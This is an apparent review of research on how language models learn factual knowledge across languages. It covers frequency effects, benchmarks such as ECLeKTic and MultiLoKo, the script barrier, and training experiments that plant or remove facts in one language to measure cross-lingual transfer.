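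Liu and colleagues repeated their analysis without name pairs that are spelled the same in several languages. This removed about a fifth of the facts in French, Spanish and Catalan, and the trend held in every language. However, they compared spellings only among their 12 languages, so a Catalan pair could still match documents in Italian or Portuguese.

A more serious problem is that well-known facts may be frequent in every language. Kandpal and colleagues compared five separately collected English corpora and found that questions with many relevant documents in one tended to have many in the others (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97). If this also holds across languages, a fact with a high Catalan count usually has a high English count, and the Catalan count would predict recall in Catalan even if the model had learned everything from English. Oji and colleagues saw this happen in Persian.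 After they removed every Persian sentence that named a fact's subject, recall in Persian still rose with how often the subject had appeared in the original Persian text. This is most likely because well-known subjects are also frequent in English, and high English frequency turned out to be a condition for transfer. So the trend that Liu and colleagues found within each language doesn't prove that the model learned the facts from text in that language. Separating the effects of the two languages would require analysing both counts together or looking at facts that are common in one language and rare in the other.

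Even an accurate count may reflect a shortcut. Suppose a model has to complete "Barack Obama was born in" and picks Chicago because that city appears most often with Obama, paying no attention to "born". Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, estimated how often this happens in BERT and similar English models, which fill in missing words. Retraining each model on altered text would have been too expensive, so they used a standard formula for estimating a causal effect from existing data:

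P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over all values z

Here X is whether an answer is the one that appears most often with the subject, and Y is whether the model gives that answer. Z is how often the subject and answer appear together, grouped into five bands so that pairs are compared with others that have similar counts. The test included sentences for which the usual answer is wrong, such as "Paris is not the capital of", to catch models that give the usual answer regardless of the wording.

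If an answer was the word that appeared most often with the subject, this raised the basic BERT model's chance of giving it by about 19 percentage points. For a version of RoBERTa trained on the same text, the increase was 6 points. Averaged over 25 BERT models, the increase ranged from 2 points for birthplaces to 51 for continents and 58 for capitals. Continents and capitals make up over a third of the facts in Liu and colleagues' test. If OLMo behaves like BERT, many of its correct answers on that test may need only a strong association between two names, which would also explain why frequency predicts correct answers.

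The formula behind this estimate works only if the researchers have accounted for everything that affects both the counts and the answers, and nobody can check that from the data. The BERT models are also much smaller than OLMo-7B, and they learned to fill gaps in text rather than to continue it.

### Frequency and the form in which a model stores facts

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked whether frequency also affects how a network encodes facts. They worked in English with two OLMo models and GPT-J. A network represents a name such as Miles Davis as a list of numbers, s, and passes it through many layers to produce another list, o, from which it predicts "trumpet". The layers perform complicated operations, but for some relations a much simpler formula gives nearly the same result for almost every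 subject:

o ≈ Ws + b

W is a table of numbers and b is a list of numbers, both the same for all musicians. The researchers estimated them from eight examples of each relation. They then used the formula to edit the network's representation of Miles Davis so that the network would predict "guitar", and recorded how often such edits worked.

The success rate of the edits correlated at 0.82 with how often a relation's subjects and objects appeared together. For OLMo-7B, edits worked over 90% of the time on average once a relation's pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times. GPT-J needed about 2,000 occurrences and the smaller OLMo-1B about 4,000. Whether the occurrences came early or late in training made no difference. These figures are averages for whole relations, so they don't give the number of documents needed to learn one fact. Some relations don't fit this pattern. OLMo-7B could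 name a star's constellation 84% of the time, although each pair had appeared together only about 21 times on average and the edits worked only 44% of the time.

The simple formula works better for frequent facts, so researchers can also use a model to estimate how often something appears in its training text. Merullo and colleagues trained a statistical model on OLMo and used it to estimate how often names occur in GPT-J's corpus. Its estimates were within a factor of ten for 65% of the names, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. This method could be useful for open-weight models whose developers keep the training text secret. However, it was much less useful for estimating how often two names occur together, which studies of factual recall need to know.

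### Tests on other models

Several later studies confirm that frequency matters, and some show how much it leaves unexplained. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) trained small models of four different designs on English Wikipedia. The models got 26 to 33% of facts right when the subject and object appeared together in fewer than 1,024 sentences, and 79 to 89% when they appeared together more often. Larger models did better on the rarer facts but not consistently better on the common ones. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on over 8,900 scholarly references. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in recall across 16 of the models, and 74 to 94% within a single model family.

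Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, correlated the logarithm of a subject's frequency with accuracy on individual questions, without averaging first. The correlation was between 0.15 and 0.22 for three families of models with public training text, including OLMo 2. This isn't directly comparable with Liu and colleagues' 0.93, because Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues counted mentions of the subject alone, which predicts recall less well than counting subject and answer together. But much of the difference probably comes from averaging.

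Nishida and colleagues also asked models about the same person or thing under different names. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back, it answered "actor". In a preliminary test, 24% of such question pairs had one right answer and one wrong one. Knowledge did carry over between names to some extent, since accuracy rose with how often the corpus mentioned a person under any name, even after the researchers adjusted for how often the name in the question appeared. Small spelling differences did little harm, but pseudonyms and abbreviations did much more.

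All of these questions were in English, as were those used by Merullo and Christoph and their colleagues, so the results for 12 languages still rest on a single model. But the problem with names is likely to be worse across languages. For a model trained mostly on English, the Korean spelling of a person's name is one more alias, which shares no letters with the usual spelling and appears far less often in the training text.

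## Testing finished models for knowledge confined to one language

Researchers who can't search a model's training text can ask the finished model the same questions in several languages and compare the answers. In 2023, Qi, Fernández and Bisazza had models rank the possible answers to translated factual questions and checked whether the rankings agreed across languages. A model may have learned a well-known fact separately in each language, so newer tests use Wikipedia to find facts that probably appeared in only one language in the training text.

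### Facts from a single Wikipedia

For *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) searched the July 2023 Wikipedia in 12 languages for articles that had no equivalent in the other 11, such as the German article on Tobias Meister, the usual German voice of Brad Pitt. They took 100 such articles per language, each with at least 100 views that year, and had Google's Gemini write a question from the opening sentences of each. Annotators removed questions about general knowledge and added context that foreign readers would need, changing "Ambev", for example, to "the Brazilian brewing company, Ambev". They translated each of the remaining 384 questions into the other 11 languages. The tested models answer from memory, and another model marks their answers.

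The test has two scores. Overall success is the share of questions that a model gets right in both the source language (the language of the Wikipedia article) and another language. The transfer score is the share of the questions it gets right in the source language that it also gets right in the other language. If a model gets 60 of 100 German questions right in German, and 39 of those 60 right in Japanese, its overall success is 39% and its transfer score is 65%. Dividing overall success by the transfer score gives the model's accuracy in the source language, which is in the first column of figures below.

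| Model | Right in source language | Overall success | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 52.6% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64% | 41.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 38.8% | 67.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 34.4% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 8.7% | 40.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12% | 2.8% | 23.5% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 9% | 1.6% | 17.2% |

The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro come from a Google Research post by Goldman and Shaham (2025), also called *ECLeKTic*. The newest results are in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026), which covers tests of 20 models. Gemini 3 Flash got 60.5% of the translated questions right, 8.0 points below its accuracy in the source languages. The 60.5% isn't directly comparable with overall success, because it includes questions the model got right in translation but wrong in the original.

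Bajpai and colleagues also found a problem with the transfer score. A model often answers the same question differently on different tries. Suppose it has a 50% chance of getting each question right in any language, so that switching languages doesn't lower its accuracy. Of the questions it answers correctly in German, it will still get half wrong in Italian, and its transfer score will be 50%. A transfer score of 65% therefore doesn't mean that 35% of the model's knowledge is available only in the source language.

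Their alternative is to ask each question ten times in each language and fit a line:

share of correct tries in other languages ≈ m × share of correct tries in the source language

If a model loses no correct answers when the language switches, m is about 1. For OpenAI's open-weight models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, m was close to 0.82, even though their transfer scores were 53.5% and 61%. The larger model knew more, but both lost roughly 18% of their correct answers when the language switched. Goldman and colleagues had seen something similar in seven sizes of Qwen 2.5. Overall success kept rising with size, but the transfer score rose by only about seven points between the 14-billion-weight model and one five times larger.

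### Questions written for each language

*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) covers 31 languages and allows topics that also appear in other languages' Wikipedias. Its topics come from the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages in each language, excluding those that annotators considered well known worldwide. Native speakers wrote 500 difficult questions per language, each with one short answer. Translators then put the English questions into the other 30 languages and the questions from those languages into English.

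The best of the 11 models tested were Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, which each got about 34% of questions right when asked in the questions' original language. GPT-4o scored almost 49 points higher in its best language than in its worst. Newer models probably do much better, but the newer results available are for the English questions asked in other languages. On those, *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) reports transfer scores of 65.2 for GPT-5 and 60.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

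Translating questions into English lowered average scores, even though models usually perform better in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 6.1 points higher on average when questions stayed in their original language, Llama 3.1 405B scored 6.4 points higher, and GPT-4o 3.1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's apparent 24-point difference is an artefact, because the scoring program couldn't read the format of its answers in English. Hindi was an exception, and Bengali and Urdu also became much easier relative to other languages once translated, which suggests that the models had trouble with the languages themselves.

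Hupkes and Bogoychev also calculated consistency, using the same formula as Liu and colleagues. It divides the number of questions a model gets right in both languages by the number it gets right in at least one. No model scored above 0.46. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, this means that out of 100 local questions, it gets roughly 20 right in both languages, 15 only in the local language and 8 or 9 only in English. If it simply knew less in English, nearly all its correct English answers would also be correct in the local language, and its consistency would be about 0.8. Some of the mismatch must come from scoring, since an answer counts only if it exactly matches a listed answer, and some from questions the model can only sometimes answer.

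Whether questions in the local language get better answers depends on the model. In *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), four frontier models did 4.3 to 9.7 points better on region-specific questions in the original language, while 18 of 20 open-weight models did better in English, by up to 11.0 points. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) finds that the local language helps most in Chinese and French, and in models built in the region where the language is spoken. For most other languages, translating into English works as well or better. A likely explanation is that the local wording is closer to the text from which the model learned the fact, but many models understand English better, and in weaker models this usually matters more.

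### The script barrier

In *ECLeKTic*, transfer worked best between languages that share a writing system. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was highest from German to Indonesian (100%) and lowest from Portuguese to Japanese (23.5%). These two scores rest on only 16 German and 28 Portuguese questions, but the overall pattern is clear, and Indonesian fits it despite being unrelated to the European languages. Differences in writing system can't explain why transfer from Hindi averaged 78.6% but transfer into Hindi averaged 59.6%.

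Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tried to separate the effect of script from other differences between languages. They tested five reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, on both *ECLeKTic* and *MultiLoKo*. They then fitted a regression to the results, which for *ECLeKTic* has this form:

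chance of a correct answer = constant + 0.999 × reading score + 0.121 × same script + adjustments for the model and the source language

The reading score is the model's accuracy on a comprehension test in the language of the question. The test supplies the text, so it measures how well the model understands the language without requiring it to know any facts. "Same script" is 1 if the question and the source language share a script and 0 otherwise. A different script therefore lowers the expected accuracy by 12.1 percentage points, and by 13.3 points on *MultiLoKo*. Once the regression included script and reading score, whether the two languages were related, or even the same, made no detectable difference.

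The size of the effect depends heavily on these adjustments. In the three models for which Bandarkar and colleagues list the plain averages, accuracy on *ECLeKTic* was only six or seven points lower when the scripts differed. Translation may also contribute to the gap. A little-known name often has no agreed spelling in another script, so the translated question may be harder for anyone to answer.

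One possible cause is that the model doesn't recognise a name in another script. To test this, Bandarkar and colleagues made each model begin its thinking with a sentence giving the question's key name as written in the source language. As a control, they used the same opening without the name. Supplying the name raised accuracy by 2.1 points on average when the scripts differed and by 0.5 points when they matched. In the larger Qwen 3 model, the gap between same-script and different-script questions shrank from 6.8 points to 4.1. Names therefore seem to explain some of the barrier, but probably less than half. Even this may overstate the model's difficulty with names, because supplying the original name also removes any ambiguity that the translator introduced.

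The models almost always reasoned in English, whatever the language of the question, so reasoning in English is not enough to remove the barrier. Bandarkar and colleagues next trained two models on a few hundred worked examples of reasoning about what a name might have been before translation. The smaller Qwen 3 model improved from 18.1% to 18.9% on *ECLeKTic*, and from 15.1% to 16.3% on questions in non-Latin scripts. These gains are small, but the training examples weren't meant to teach the model the missing facts, so it was probably making better use of facts it had already learned.

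Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that the underlying cause may be disjoint token spaces.

### Absent knowledge and unreached knowledge

A model that never learned a fact needs more training text, but a better prompt might be enough if the model learned the fact and failed to retrieve it.

Goldman and colleagues tested this by giving Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly specific hints:

| Added to the question | Overall success |
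|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.5% |
| Advice to use knowledge from other languages | 35.3% |
| Name of the source language | 41.4% |
| Source language and title of the Wikipedia article | 47.4% |
| The passage itself, in the source language | 94.3% |

The last row shows that the model can read a passage in one language and answer in another, so most of its failures in the original test were failures to recall the fact. Naming the source language raised accuracy by seven points, which is good evidence that the model had stored some answers it wasn't retrieving. Not all of this gain is cross-lingual, because accuracy in the source language also rose, from 55% to 59%. The article's title is a less reliable hint because it can give away the answer, as "Tobias Meister" does for the question about Brad Pitt's German voice actor.

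When the relevant text is in the prompt, a model might still be more confident if the question is in the same language as the text. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, tested this with three small open-weight models by measuring the probability of a fixed answer when the languages of the question and the supporting document matched and when they differed. The probability was higher with matching languages in 25 of 30 comparisons, but only six differences were statistically significant, and one of those was in the opposite direction. The fixed answer was always in the document's language, so a question in another language may have lowered its probability simply because models tend to reply in the language of the question. The experiment also concerns documents in the prompt, so it provides little evidence about recall from training.

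Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, tried to reach more of what models already know by having them work through a question in other languages. A typical prompt tells the model, in the language of the question, to translate the question, answer it, and translate the answer back. These are their detailed results on *ECLeKTic*:

| Method | Correct answers |
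|---|---|
| Direct answer in the language of the question | 38.4% |
| Reasoning in the language of the question | 44.6% |
| Reasoning in English | 47.6% |
| Reasoning in the source language, which the prompt names | 51.0% |
| Reasoning in a language the model picks after considering where the fact comes from | 53.1% |
| Thirteen attempts of this last kind, combined into one answer | 59.3% |

Reasoning alone adds about six points, and letting the model choose a suitable language adds more than eight more. The model received no new information, so it must have already known some of these answers, or at least enough related facts to guess better. For example, an Italian question asked where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz got his degree. The model made a plausible but wrong guess, the University of Buenos Aires, when working in English, but correctly named the National University of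 La Plata when working in Spanish.

Other successes may depend more on spelling than on memory. One question, written in Japanese, was which company built the Preconsa district. When the model translated the question into English, it rendered the name as "Prikon" and had no information about it. In Spanish it recovered the name "Preconsa" and answered that the builder was PRECONSA. It could have guessed that answer from the correctly spelled name in the question.

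The model's answers varied more when it switched language between separate attempts than within one reply. Diskind and colleagues also had it work through several languages in a single reply, but it kept its first answer in 99% of cases. With separate attempts, at least one of the 13 was right for 81.7% of questions, but the model then had to choose between the answers, and the combined result was more than 20 points lower.

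The 81.7% may include lucky guesses as well as answers the model knew, because it had 13 attempts at each question, as Diskind and colleagues caution. When all 13 attempts were in the language of the question, at least one was correct 71.6% of the time. The gain from 38.4% to 53.1% with a single attempt is a safer minimum for how much the model knew but didn't retrieve, though it may also include some better guesses.

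Models also often fail to retrieve facts they know when no transfer between languages is needed. In a second test, Diskind and colleagues used facts that Wikipedia covers in all the languages tested. Accuracy rose from about 55% with direct answers to about 70% when the model chose its language. Even for questions in English, it rose from 66.5% to 75.5%. A model that fails to answer in one language may well have been trained on text in that language that contains the fact.

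Showing that knowledge is absent is harder, because an untried prompt might still retrieve it. *INCLUDE-2.0* finds likely cases by looking for regional questions on which 23 models together do no better than chance in either English or the original language. These questions are concentrated in particular countries, which suggests gaps in what the models learned about those places. When a frontier model answers a question correctly in only one of the two languages, that language is the original one 61 to 73% of the time. In those cases, the model probably knows the answer but fails to retrieve it when asked in English.

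### What a Wikipedia article can stand in for

In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman and colleagues assume that if only the German Wikipedia has an article, its contents appeared several times in a model's German training text and rarely or never in the training text for the other 11 languages. For closed models, nobody outside the companies that trained them can check either assumption.

The first assumption looks wrong for the OLMo family, whose training text was filtered for English. When Olmo 3.1, one of the five models in the study of scripts, gets a question from the Korean Wikipedia wrong, its training text may not have contained the fact in any language. Olmo 2 7B gets only 9% of the *ECLeKTic* questions right in their source languages, so its low overall success mainly reflects missing knowledge.

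The second assumption is doubtful for every model. A fact with no Japanese Wikipedia article may still appear in a Japanese news report, a fan site or a machine-translated web page, and a model that learned it there would seem to have transferred it from German. Goldman and Shaham acknowledge that models may learn about these topics from other sources. The risk is greater for newer models, because editors have been adding articles since July 2023 and the questions and answers have been online in all 12 languages since 2025. Some of the improvement from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 3 could therefore come from wider exposure to the facts.

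*MultiLoKo* provides some evidence that Wikipedia isn't the main source of what models know. Hupkes and Bogoychev put questions from less visited Wikipedia pages into a separate test set. Models averaged 21% on these questions, compared with 24% on questions from more visited pages. A typical training corpus would include both kinds of page, so the difference probably comes from how often the topics appear elsewhere, which fits the studies of fact frequency.

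The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. If one model loses less accuracy than another when local questions are translated into English, it may transfer knowledge between languages better, or, as Hupkes and Bogoychev point out, its English training text may have covered those topics better.

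## Training experiments that plant or remove facts

Researchers who train their own model can plant invented facts in the training text of one language, or remove real ones. This gives them much better control over whether the model could have learned a fact directly.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) planted facts in English only. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They resumed training OLMo models from saved checkpoints, inserted each passage up to ten times at intervals of 100 steps, and measured the probability the model assigned to the planted facts after every step. The probability jumped after each exposure, then fell as the model trained on other text. Exact repeats raised it more than paraphrases did, but the model also forgot them faster,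 and by step 2,000 the two had about the same effect. A model with seven billion parameters gained more from each exposure than one with a billion. Later checkpoints gained no more than early ones.

Chang and colleagues infer from the rate of forgetting that if the gaps between exposures to a fact are too long, the model loses each small gain before the next exposure and never learns the fact, however long training lasts. This would be a serious problem for languages with little text, unless exposures in a language with more text also count.

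### Planting the same fact in two languages

For *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, published in September 2026, Adam Gaber and colleagues prepared 2,048 invented facts with the help of other language models. One was "Neltis is a podcast about the business of coffee". For each fact, they generated 200 to 300 short documents per language, written like blog posts, advertisements or forum replies.

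They trained bilingual models from scratch on text that was half English and half Arabic or Russian, and mixed in these documents at set rates. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, giving 16 combinations of counts with 128 facts in each. Names are written in the script of the document, so the Arabic text about the podcast never contains the letters "Neltis". After training, the models answered multiple-choice questions about every fact in both languages. One question asks whether Arqous, an invented spice, comes from the stalks of celery, carrots, parsley or spinach.

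To compare the value of documents in the two languages, Gaber and colleagues fitted a straight-line formula to the results:

accuracy in English = a + b × English documents + c × Arabic documents

cross-lingual equivalence score = 100 × c / b

Here a is the predicted accuracy for a fact the model never saw, b is the gain from each English document, and c is the gain in English from each Arabic document. The score is 100% if an Arabic document helps the model answer in English as much as an English one does, and 0% if it doesn't help at all.

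In the English–Arabic model with 360 million weights, a was 0.489, b was 0.000490 and c was 0.00000312. The formula predicts 98% accuracy in English for a fact with 1,000 English documents and no Arabic ones (0.489 + 0.490). For a fact with 1,000 Arabic documents and no English ones, it predicts 49% (0.489 + 0.003), about the same as for a fact the model never saw. The score is 100 × 0.00000312 / 0.000490, or 0.64%, so 1,000 Arabic documents raise English accuracy about as much as six English ones.

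Averaged over both directions, the English–Arabic score was 0.9%. The English–Russian score was 1.9%, and an English–Arabic model with seven billion weights scored 5.9%. These scores are all very low, but imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.9% runs from −5.5% to 7.4%, which includes the larger model's score, so the apparent benefit of size could be noise. Slightly negative scores are best read as zero.

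The small bilingual model predicted ordinary English text slightly better than a model trained on the English half alone, so something general about language seems to have transferred from the Arabic text even though the planted facts did not. Two common remedies did little to help the facts transfer. Swapping words in the training documents for their translations raised the score to 2.2% at best, and rewarding the model for having similar internal states on matching passages raised it to 2.5%.

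### Two copies of English

English and Arabic differ in grammar, vocabulary and script, and any of these could be the obstacle. To isolate the effect of tokens, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two "languages" that were both English. They gave each of the 65,536 tokens in the vocabulary a second ID, so "the" might be token 262 in one copy of English and token 65,798 in the other. The two copies have the same grammar and split words in the same places, but they share no tokens.

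The models transferred no facts between the copies. The score was −2.6% for the small model and −1.5% for the large one, and −0.1% when both copies contained the same documents apart from the planted facts. The models had in effect learned English twice. A network stores each token as a list of numbers called its embedding. The embeddings of the two copies had much the same overall structure, but a token's embedding bore almost no resemblance to that of its counterpart in the other copy. Bandarkar and colleagues had suggested that disjoint token spaces are one cause of the script barrier. This experiment is strong evidence that disjoint token spaces alone can block the transfer of facts, at least in models of this size.

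Gaber and colleagues then forced each token to share part of its embedding with its twin:

| Share of the embedding in common | Equivalence score |
|---|---|
| 0% | −2.6% |
| 20% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 82.7% |
| 90% | 95.8% |
| 99% | 99.1% |

They tested nothing between 20% and 50%, so the jump they describe as a sharp threshold could also be a fairly steady rise.

Sharing a few whole tokens also worked well. When the copies shared only the most frequent 2% of their tokens, which make up half of running text, the score was 59.9%. The frequency of the shared tokens mattered as well as their number. Of two sets that each contained 8% of the vocabulary, sharing the one that covered 69% of the text gave a score of 66.9%, while sharing the one that covered 47% gave 51.7%.

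In another test, each token started with the same embedding as its twin, but the two could change separately during training. The score was 78.6%. Gaber and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the embeddings diverging during training. Most of the benefit remained, so an initial link between two vocabularies may be useful even if nothing enforces it later.

The two copies are a harder case than most real pairs of languages. Arabic web pages, for example, contain digits, web addresses and brand names in Latin letters, and a few are bilingual. A model can use all of these to connect the languages.

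### Writing Arabic with English tokens

If separate tokens are the obstacle, giving Arabic and English the same tokens should help. Gaber and colleagues did this with word-wise translation, which replaces each Arabic word with an English one from a dictionary of 11 million entries and keeps the Arabic word order and grammar. The Arabic for "The disjoint languages failed to share knowledge" becomes "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". When two Arabic words have the same English translation, a number is added to one of the translations, as in "dog" and "dog1", so that a program can turn the text back into Arabic.

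| Languages and model size | Original script | Word-wise translation |
|---|---|---|
| English–Arabic, 360 million weights | 0.9% | 12.6% |
| English–Arabic, 7 billion weights | 5.9% | 12.5% |
| English–Russian, 360 million weights | 1.9% | 23.3% |

The improvement depends on matching words by meaning. When the dictionary entries were shuffled so that each Arabic word was replaced with an unrelated English one, the English–Arabic score fell to 3.0%. Spelling the Arabic words in Latin letters gave a score of −0.3%. This may be why transliteration has mostly helped closely related languages, which have many similar words with the same meaning.

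Even after word-by-word translation, an Arabic document was worth only about an eighth of an English one, whereas two copies of English with fully shared tokens score 100% by definition. Some of the gap may come from faults in the dictionary and some from real differences between the languages. Tying only half of each embedding gave 1.7% for the translated Arabic, compared with 82.7% for the copies of English. Disjoint tokens are therefore enough to keep facts separate, but replacing them with shared tokens isn't enough to remove the separation.

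Word-wise translation makes Arabic text about 30% longer in tokens and Russian text about 23% longer, so generating the same content takes more computation. With a fixed training budget, the small model was also trained on about 23% fewer Arabic documents. It predicted English text better than the ordinary bilingual model did, and Arabic text less than half a per cent worse. But because the model can't distinguish the two languages, someone has to choose the output language in advance, and the model can't mix languages in one reply. Keeping 1% of each embedding separate would let the model distinguish them, and it lowered the score only to 10.5%.

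The figure of 12.6% also depends heavily on the straight-line formula. Accuracy actually rises quickly over the first few hundred documents and then levels off, so the line fits poorly. For English questions in the small English–Arabic model, it predicts 49% for facts the model never saw, although guessing among four options should give about 25%. Gaber and colleagues also tried a curved formula:

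accuracy = a × log(English documents + r × Arabic documents + 1) + b

In this formula, r is the number of English documents that one Arabic document is worth. The curve fits better than the straight line, but it gives a score of 0.49% with word-wise translation and 0.15% without. At 0.49%, 1,000 Arabic documents are worth about five English ones. Those five still provide about a quarter of the gain from 1,000 English documents, because the first few documents help the most. Gaber and colleagues prefer the straight line because the curve can fit the same data with quite different values of r.

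Word-wise translation helps under both formulas, but how much is uncertain. Without word-wise translation, the larger English–Arabic model also scores lower than the smaller one under the curved formula (0.09% against 0.15%), which is another reason to doubt that size helped. Each score comes from a single training run, so the confidence intervals don't include the variation between runs. The Arabic text was machine-translated from English, but the same pattern appears with the Russian text, which was not.

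### Whether the model can tell the languages apart

Shared tokens may also help for another reason. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, argue that a model keeps each language's facts separate if it learns to tell the languages apart before it learns the facts. They trained tiny models, with about two million weights, on artificial languages that used different sentence patterns to state the same invented births and deaths. The models recalled over 99% of facts in the language they had learned them in, but between 40% and 100% in the other language.

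Two properties of the text made transfer worse. One was a link between language and content, as when Spanish text mentions Spanish cities more often. The language then helps predict the city, so the model tends to learn to use it as a cue early in training. When Blum and colleagues added facts that made each city and year equally common in both languages, transfer improved even if no fact appeared in both. The other property was that the language was easy to identify. With text split into single characters, transfer was better when both languages used lower-case letters than when one used capitals. This could explain why a language with its own script, like Greek, is at a disadvantage even when it is related to English.

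In the experiment with two copies of English, however, transfer failed even when both copies contained the same documents, so that a text's language gave almost no information about its content. It also failed when the copies used the same set of tokens with different meanings, which makes it impossible to identify the language from a single token. Blum and colleagues spelled names, cities and years identically in both languages, which gave their models a direct link between the two versions of a fact that the models with two copies of English lacked. Both explanations could be right. Shared tokens with the same meaning could provide the link, and a model could be less likely to use it when the languages are easy to tell apart.

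Translated text may not always be enough to link what a model learns in different languages. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, find that small models keep languages almost entirely separate early in training, and that adding synthetic parallel text can fail to help even when the models learn that text easily.

### Removing real facts from Persian text

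Oji and colleagues started with a 572-million-parameter model trained on 187 billion tokens of English and code. They removed real facts from Persian text in FineWeb2, then continued the model's pretraining on 60.5 billion tokens of that text, with some English and code mixed in so that the model wouldn't forget what it had learned.

Their test set, SIFT (Stratified Intervention Facts for Transfer), has 500 facts of 20 kinds. Of these, 386 are about subjects known around the world, such as Albert Einstein, and 114 are about subjects from the Persian-speaking world. A Persian speaker wrote five sentence patterns for each kind of fact. The researchers filled each pattern with the right answer and four wrong ones, and took the most probable version as the model's choice, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

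Oji and colleagues trained five models that differed only in what they removed from the Persian text:

- One model got the full Persian text.
- One got the text without sentences that named both the subject and the object of a fact, such as Einstein and Princeton. This removed 0.6% of the tokens.
- One got the text without any sentence that named a subject, which removed 8.5%.
- One got neutral sentences in place of those that named a subject, so that it still saw the name.
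- One got the text without a random selection of sentences that named no subject or object, which removed 7.8%.

The random removal shows whether a model does worse simply because it has less text.

| Model | Right in Persian, all facts | Right in Persian, if right in English | Right in Persian, if wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Full Persian text | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
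| Subject and object never in one sentence | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| No mention of the subject | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Subject only in neutral sentences | 28.0% | 35.6% | 19.7% |
| Random sentences removed | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |

Random removal did no harm, so the drop to 32.4% comes from the missing facts. Removing only the sentences with both names left a lot of evidence behind. Of the facts the model didn't know in English, it still got 30.1% right in Persian, probably because a text can name Einstein in one sentence and say in the next that he died in Princeton. Removing every mention of the subject lowered this figure to 24.4%, almost the same as for the English-only model.

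The experiment leaves open whether seeing a name in Persian helps a model connect it to what it knows from English. The neutral sentences lowered accuracy in the table, but when the researchers worded the test as questions and answers, the model trained with neutral sentences did better than the one trained with no mention of the subject (31.1% against 28.2%).

These figures use hard distractors, wrong answers chosen to be close to the right one. Oji and colleagues also tested random distractors, drawn from the answers to other facts of the same kind. With random distractors, the model that never saw the subjects in Persian got 49.9% of the facts it knew in English right in Persian, compared with 39.9% with hard ones. So about ten points of apparent transfer came from cues such as a Persian-sounding name. The English-only model also rose, from 27.5% to 33.7%.

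### How limited the transfer into Persian is

Oji and colleagues call the transfer "very limited" because the model couldn't use most of its English facts in Persian. The raw figure of 39.9% overstates the transfer because it includes lucky guesses. If the model guesses correctly 27.5% of the time when it can't use a fact, as the English-only model did, then a score of 39.9% means it can use about 17% of its English facts in Persian, or one in six.

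But the same calculation gives only 44% for the model that trained on the full Persian text. By this measure, English knowledge alone closed almost two-fifths of the gap between knowing no Persian and having read all the Persian text, without any Persian sentences that named the subject. Across all 500 facts, including those the model didn't know in English, it still closed almost a third of the gap (from 26.0% to 32.4%, compared with 46.6% for the model trained on the full Persian text). "Limited" describes this result fairly, but "very limited" is too strong.

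The 12.4-point gap between 27.5% and 39.9% is also uncertain. Each percentage is based on fewer than 280 facts, which gives a margin of roughly eight points either way, and each model was trained only once. However, other evidence also indicates that English helped. A model trained from scratch on the full Persian text got 35.0% right in Persian, compared with 46.6% for the model that had learned English first, though some of that difference could come from better general language skills.

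The amount of transfer also varied with the kind of fact. Accuracy at naming the country a city is the capital of fell from 96% with the full text to 48% without any mention of the subject. Accuracy on places of death stayed close to guessing in every model, so those questions don't measure transfer.

Facts about worldwide subjects seemed to transfer from English to Persian better than Persian-related ones. Of the questions the model answered correctly in English, it also answered 41.5% of the worldwide ones correctly in Persian, but only 25.0% of the Persian-related ones. The 25.0% is based on about 24 questions, six of which it got right, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 45%. The model also got only 21.1% of all Persian-related questions right in English, about what guessing would give, so it probably didn't know most of those 24 facts.

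This fits the English training text, in which the typical Persian-related subject appeared 284 times and the typical worldwide subject 196,000 times. The result is good evidence that the model had learned little about Persian subjects from English, but it is almost no help in judging whether such facts would transfer less well if the model had learned them.

### Why the two experiments give different pictures

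An equivalence score of 0.9% for Arabic suggests that almost nothing transfers between languages, while the Persian results suggest that a useful minority of facts do. Much of the difference probably comes from how often each subject appeared in the training text. Gaber and colleagues planted each fact at most about 1,000 times per language. Oji and colleagues found that subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions also transferred at close to chance, so the two experiments are consistent where their frequencies overlap. For subjects with between 100,000 and ten million mentions, the model correctly recalled in Persian 46 to 51% of the facts it knew in English.

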